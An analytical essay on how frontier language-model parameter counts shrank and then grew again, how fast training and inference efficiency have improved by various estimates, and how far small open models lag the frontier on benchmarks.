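Frontier models became smaller for a while. Erdil describes how they grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that growth had continued, models with close to 10 trillion parameters would have appeared by the end of 2024. Instead, he estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

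Erdil based these estimates on speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also generated text roughly twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the version in between. He says his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to size, such as better chips and software. If his estimates are right, OpenAI cut the model's size ninefold in 14 months while improving it, which is again a halving every 4.4 months.

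Erdil gives several reasons for the reversal. After ChatGPT, companies had to answer far more requests than they had planned for, which favoured overtraining smaller models and distilling large ones. The Chinchilla results had also shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Reasoning models generate many tokens for every one the user sees, so a low cost per token matters more. Synthetic data let developers use more computation in training without enlarging the model.

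He expected models to stop shrinking, because developers could correct the old ratio of parameters to text only once and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. He also thought that very small models would run into limits even with excellent data, and that larger models would make better use of the growing amount of computation for reasoning, since small ones might lose track of long contexts or miss complex patterns. He gave about an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

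The Densing Law's data run from February 2023 to April 2025, and developers were making these one-time corrections during much of that period. The required size may therefore fall more slowly in future than it did then.

The return to larger models took longer than Erdil expected. OpenAI released the very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 is smaller, because computation also depends on the amount of training text. The article attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to reasoning training, which for a time gave similar gains at a much lower cost. xAI was one exception. Alan Thompson, who compiles estimates of model sizes, puts its Grok 3 and Grok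 4 at about 3 trillion parameters.

By 2026, open-weight models, whose sizes are public, had clearly grown. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of Llama 3.3, which was one of the two best open models 19 months earlier. Erdil's first forecast is hard to check because the leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but he was right that models would stop shrinking.

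Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years. This five-year average doesn't show the fall and recovery in their size, and Omdia published it two months before Kimi K3 came out. Omdia also found that developers now call models with 7 to 14 billion parameters "small", a word that once meant about 100 million.

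The new large models are mixtures of experts, which have more parameters in total than their predecessors but use fewer for each token. Large 2, from the French company Mistral in 2024, used all of its 123 billion parameters for every token. Mistral's Large 4, from October 2026, has one trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The total rose eightfold while the active count fell by 60%. Developers have cut the computation needed for each token but still choose to store far more in the weights, even though smaller models would be cheaper to run.

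## Historical trends in training compute, and how long small models lag

Researchers started tracking the computation needed to train a model before they started tracking the number of parameters it needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year and a 22,000-fold fall in total. The estimate covers only pre-training.

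Such estimates express progress as a multiplier. If an old method needs ten times as much computation as a new one to reach the same performance, the multiplier is 10. Researchers can estimate the multiplier by plotting the least computation any model had used to reach a given score by each date, by fitting a statistical model to data from many released models, or by running the old and new methods side by side.

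The first two approaches depend on scarce data. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, by a co-author of the 2024 estimate, collects estimates that efficiency grows roughly 3 to 20 times a year, with error ranges from about 1.1 to 300. Plotting the models that used the least training computation to reach a given performance can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If that gain recurred every month, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold in a year. The statistical model in the 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The post's own guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

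### Why less computation need not mean fewer parameters

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so a better method can save computation by getting more out of each parameter or each token. A tenfold gain of either kind would cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of ten, but a small model would benefit much more from the gain per parameter. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a one-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens has a loss of 2.26. If each parameter were as effective as ten, the loss would fall to 2.06. If each token were as effective as ten, the loss would fall only to 2.21, and further gains per token could never take it below 2.17.

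An Epoch AI researcher and his colleagues tried to estimate from historical data how much progress came from better use of data and how much from better use of parameters. Most seemed to come from better use of data, but the estimates had very wide ranges, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The long-run fall in training computation is therefore poor evidence that each parameter has become more useful.

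The number of parameters needed to match an older model can also fall faster than the training computation. LFM3-1.7B, which matches or beats the original GPT-4 on some short, checkable problems, took about $2.2\times10^{23}$ operations to pre-train. GPT-4 took $2.1\times10^{25}$, according to Epoch AI's database. The computation fell about 94-fold in 43 months, or 3.6-fold a year, while the parameters fell more than 1,000-fold, or sevenfold a year, if GPT-4's reported size is right. The difference comes from overtraining, and by the Chinchilla estimate, more overtraining would improve a model of this size only a little.

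### Gains that grow with the training budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. The components included the activation function, the way the network encodes each token's position, the normalisation of signals between layers, the schedule for the size of training steps, and the optimiser, which calculates those steps.

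Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. The newer components saved a factor of 7.9 when combined with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers raised the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

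To explain the rest, the team trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the training budget. If $C$ is the training computation, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers and $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs. The saving from using a transformer therefore grows as

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

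so each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles it. The measured saving was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, it reaches 352-fold.

Changing the balance between model size and data also helped more at large scale. Under an influential 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of any extra computation should go to larger models. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which saved a further factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. All the other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the combined factor to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

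Over a decade, better algorithms may have made a training run of $10^{16}$ operations only 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips under Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for developers with small budgets has been far slower than earlier work assumed.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down moves the total to between 485 and 35,860, and this is the milder of two sensitivity tests. The team also ran no experiments on data quality or post-training.

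"Small" here means a small training budget, not a small model. LFM3 used about 17 times the computation of the 2023 budget, so its developer could have gained most of the transformer's advantage. More relevant to one-billion-parameter models, transformers with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as fast as modern ones (exponents of 0.089 and 0.093). Small changes to the transformer after 2017 therefore seem to have added little at any scale, and the large improvement in small models since 2023 probably came mostly from better data, longer training and post-training.

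### Whether technique matters more below the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about small developers. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

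Here $y$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, $C$ is its training compute, $\delta_t$ depends on the release period, $\nu_j$ depends on the developer, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. Scale therefore explains 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models.

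At a fixed, lower level of performance, technique mattered much more. The least training compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

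The 15% level is very low, equivalent to about 24% correct on a test where guessing scores about 10%, so a rapid fall in the compute needed to reach it doesn't mean that small models are approaching the frontier. The calculation also counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so a distilled student appears to need little compute even if training its teacher took a lot.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed dataset and tested changes in network design and training method up to 2023. Mertens and colleagues measured exam scores from 2022 onwards, when almost every model was already a transformer. Their developer and model effects include better data, fine-tuning and teacher models, which Gundlach's team did not test. A small developer could therefore have gained a great deal from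 better training material even if better architectures helped it little.

The one real disagreement between the studies is whether an improvement in technique is worth the same multiple of computation at every scale. The regression assumes it is, while Gundlach's team found that some improvements are worth more at large scale. If they are right, some of the gains the regression attributes to computation came from methods that work well only with a lot of it. Both studies still imply that the largest models benefited most from growing budgets, an advantage that a developer of small models cannot fully copy.

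### A contest for tiny models

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest tested how much ingenuity alone can improve a very small model. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the 1,810 submissions from March and April 2026. Entrants had to fit their code and compressed weights into 16 MB and train the model in under ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At 6 bits per weight, 16 MB holds about 21 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the number in Karpathy's proposed core.

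The score was the number of bits a model needed to encode each byte of unseen web text. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 in 43 days, an improvement of 13.6%. It fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, 0.06 in the next 30, and less than 0.01 in the last eight.

Much of the early progress came from fixing weaknesses in a deliberately simple baseline. Giving the model more of the preceding text during scoring lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Rounding weights to 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 MB, which entrants used for more and wider layers.

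Most techniques that seemed helpful across the whole contest, including running the same layers more than once, as Ouro does, made little difference among the 429 strongest entries. The clear exception was blending the network's predictions with those of an n-gram model, a table of how often each item follows a short sequence of others. Strong entries whose n-gram model could fall back to shorter sequences scored 0.080 better on average than the rest. This is only a correlation, since entrants changed several things at once, but it fits the evidence that a small network benefits from a separate store for what it would otherwise have to memorise.

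The contest is weak evidence against Karpathy's plan. Gains at a fixed size shrank quickly, but entrants could train their models for only ten minutes, and the models were tested on ordinary web text. The contest therefore didn't test whether a purified training set or long reasoning training would help.

### How fast a past frontier becomes cheap to match

Matching GPT-4 with a one-billion-parameter model means catching up with an old frontier, which is easier than advancing the current one. Later developers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the output of the models they want to match. Researchers disagree about whether the computation needed to catch up falls about threefold a year or as much as 60-fold.

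The higher figure comes from plotting the models that reached each level of Artificial Analysis' general index with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average over the levels. The median, which Epoch AI lists in its collection of estimates, is 16-fold. Results for individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on a few of them.

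The results can depend heavily on which model reached a level first. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the computation. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week; Grok 3 used far more computation than it needed to reach 45 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B may also have used more computation than its performance required. But leaving out both models lowers the average only from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

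Llama 3.1 405B was the first model in this data to reach 25 points on the index, in July 2024. A year later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B reached the same level with less than 1/300 of the parameters. That places a model close to Karpathy's size above GPT-4, which scores 21.5. However, these scores may overstate the progress of small models, because the index combines ten public benchmarks, and newer models benefit from long reasoning and from training aimed at similar tasks.

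Much of the dispute is about what to count. The threefold estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while the higher ones also include distillation, post-training and some tuning for benchmarks. A supporter and a critic of one of the higher estimates each forecast how much the training compute needed to reach a particular score would fall over the following year, and their central figures were 20-fold and 13-fold.

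The parameter counts in the table are based on these rates and on the assumption that developers shrink the model and its training text by the same factor, so model size falls with the square root of training compute.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in computation | Implied yearly fall in parameters | Years for a 1,000-fold fall in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small training runs, 2012–2023 | 1.35-fold | 1.2-fold | 46 |
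| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 13 |
| A low MMLU-Pro score, major developers | about 7-fold | 2.7-fold | 7 |
| Epoch AI post's guess, with post-training | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 6 |
| Catching up, median | 16-fold | 4-fold | 5 |
| Catching up, weighted average | about 60-fold | 7.7-fold | 3.4 |

The Densing Law implies a lag of about three years, close to the last row. The lag can be this short partly because developers of small models have increased the amount of training text rather than reducing it.

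### How far small models lag

Lag is easier to measure than efficiency because it requires only scores and release dates. Using models released up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on one high-end gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The average lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for whichever of two answers they prefer.

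These models are small compared with those run in data centres, but they can be up to 40 times the size of Karpathy's one-billion-parameter core. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, plus working memory for a context of 8,000 tokens. The limit for the previous card was about 28 billion parameters.

Individual scores give a rough idea of the lag for much smaller models. LFM3-1.7B scored 63.4% on GPQA Diamond in October 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model above that level was OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, so LFM3 was just over 22 months behind. VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored 46.7% in November 2025, was about 20 months behind Claude 3 Opus. On competition mathematics, VibeThinker-1.5B matched DeepSeek-R1 only ten months after R1's release.

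LFM3's lag agrees surprisingly well with the Densing Law. At one halving every 3.5 months, going from 40 billion parameters to 1.7 billion takes about 4.6 halvings, or 16 months. Adding the seven-month lag for 40-billion-parameter models gives a predicted lag of 23 months. The match could easily be luck, since it rests on one model and one test. The same calculation would fail for factual recall, which has hardly improved at a fixed model size.

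Size is only one cause of lag. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI had found a three-month gap for the period up to October 2025. The leading open models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so this gap reflects differences in computing budgets, data and methods. These differences probably also explain some of the lag of small open models.

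The four-month figure also depends on a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up when its index score is not significantly worse than the closed model's. Requiring a higher score raises the average to six months. The index includes only models with enough public results, so counting unreleased models would raise the average further.

Private tests suggest a longer delay. In 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind across nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind across eight benchmarks with private questions. Developers of open models may train more heavily for public tests. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. Some of the private questions may also have reached closed developers, which would exaggerate the gap.

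Epoch AI thinks small models are more likely to have been optimised for particular benchmarks, so they could be affected even more. If LFM3's lag also doubled on private tests, the model would be nearly four years behind on GPQA-like science questions, but nobody has measured this.

### Why cheaper models need not be smaller

By most estimates, the cost of using AI has fallen even faster than training efficiency has improved. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This is about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

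In their best-known example, the cost fell faster than average. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at 725-fold. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

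Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models and allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. The restriction matters because a falling price may reflect competition instead of technical progress, as *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* explains. Many companies can host the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it.

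The cost of an answer depends on how many tokens the model writes, how many parameters it uses for each token, what each operation costs and how much profit the seller adds. Costs can therefore fall 13-fold a year without the parameters needed for a given score falling as fast, which would be 1,000-fold in less than three years. Suppose a developer halves the length of the reasoning, cuts the active parameters to a third, and runs the model on chips that do each operation at half the price. An answer then costs a twelfth as much, even if the total number of parameters has grown. Across Mistral's recent models, total parameters rose while active parameters fell. OpenAI has not published the size of o3 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so their 725-fold difference in cost can't be converted into a difference in parameters.
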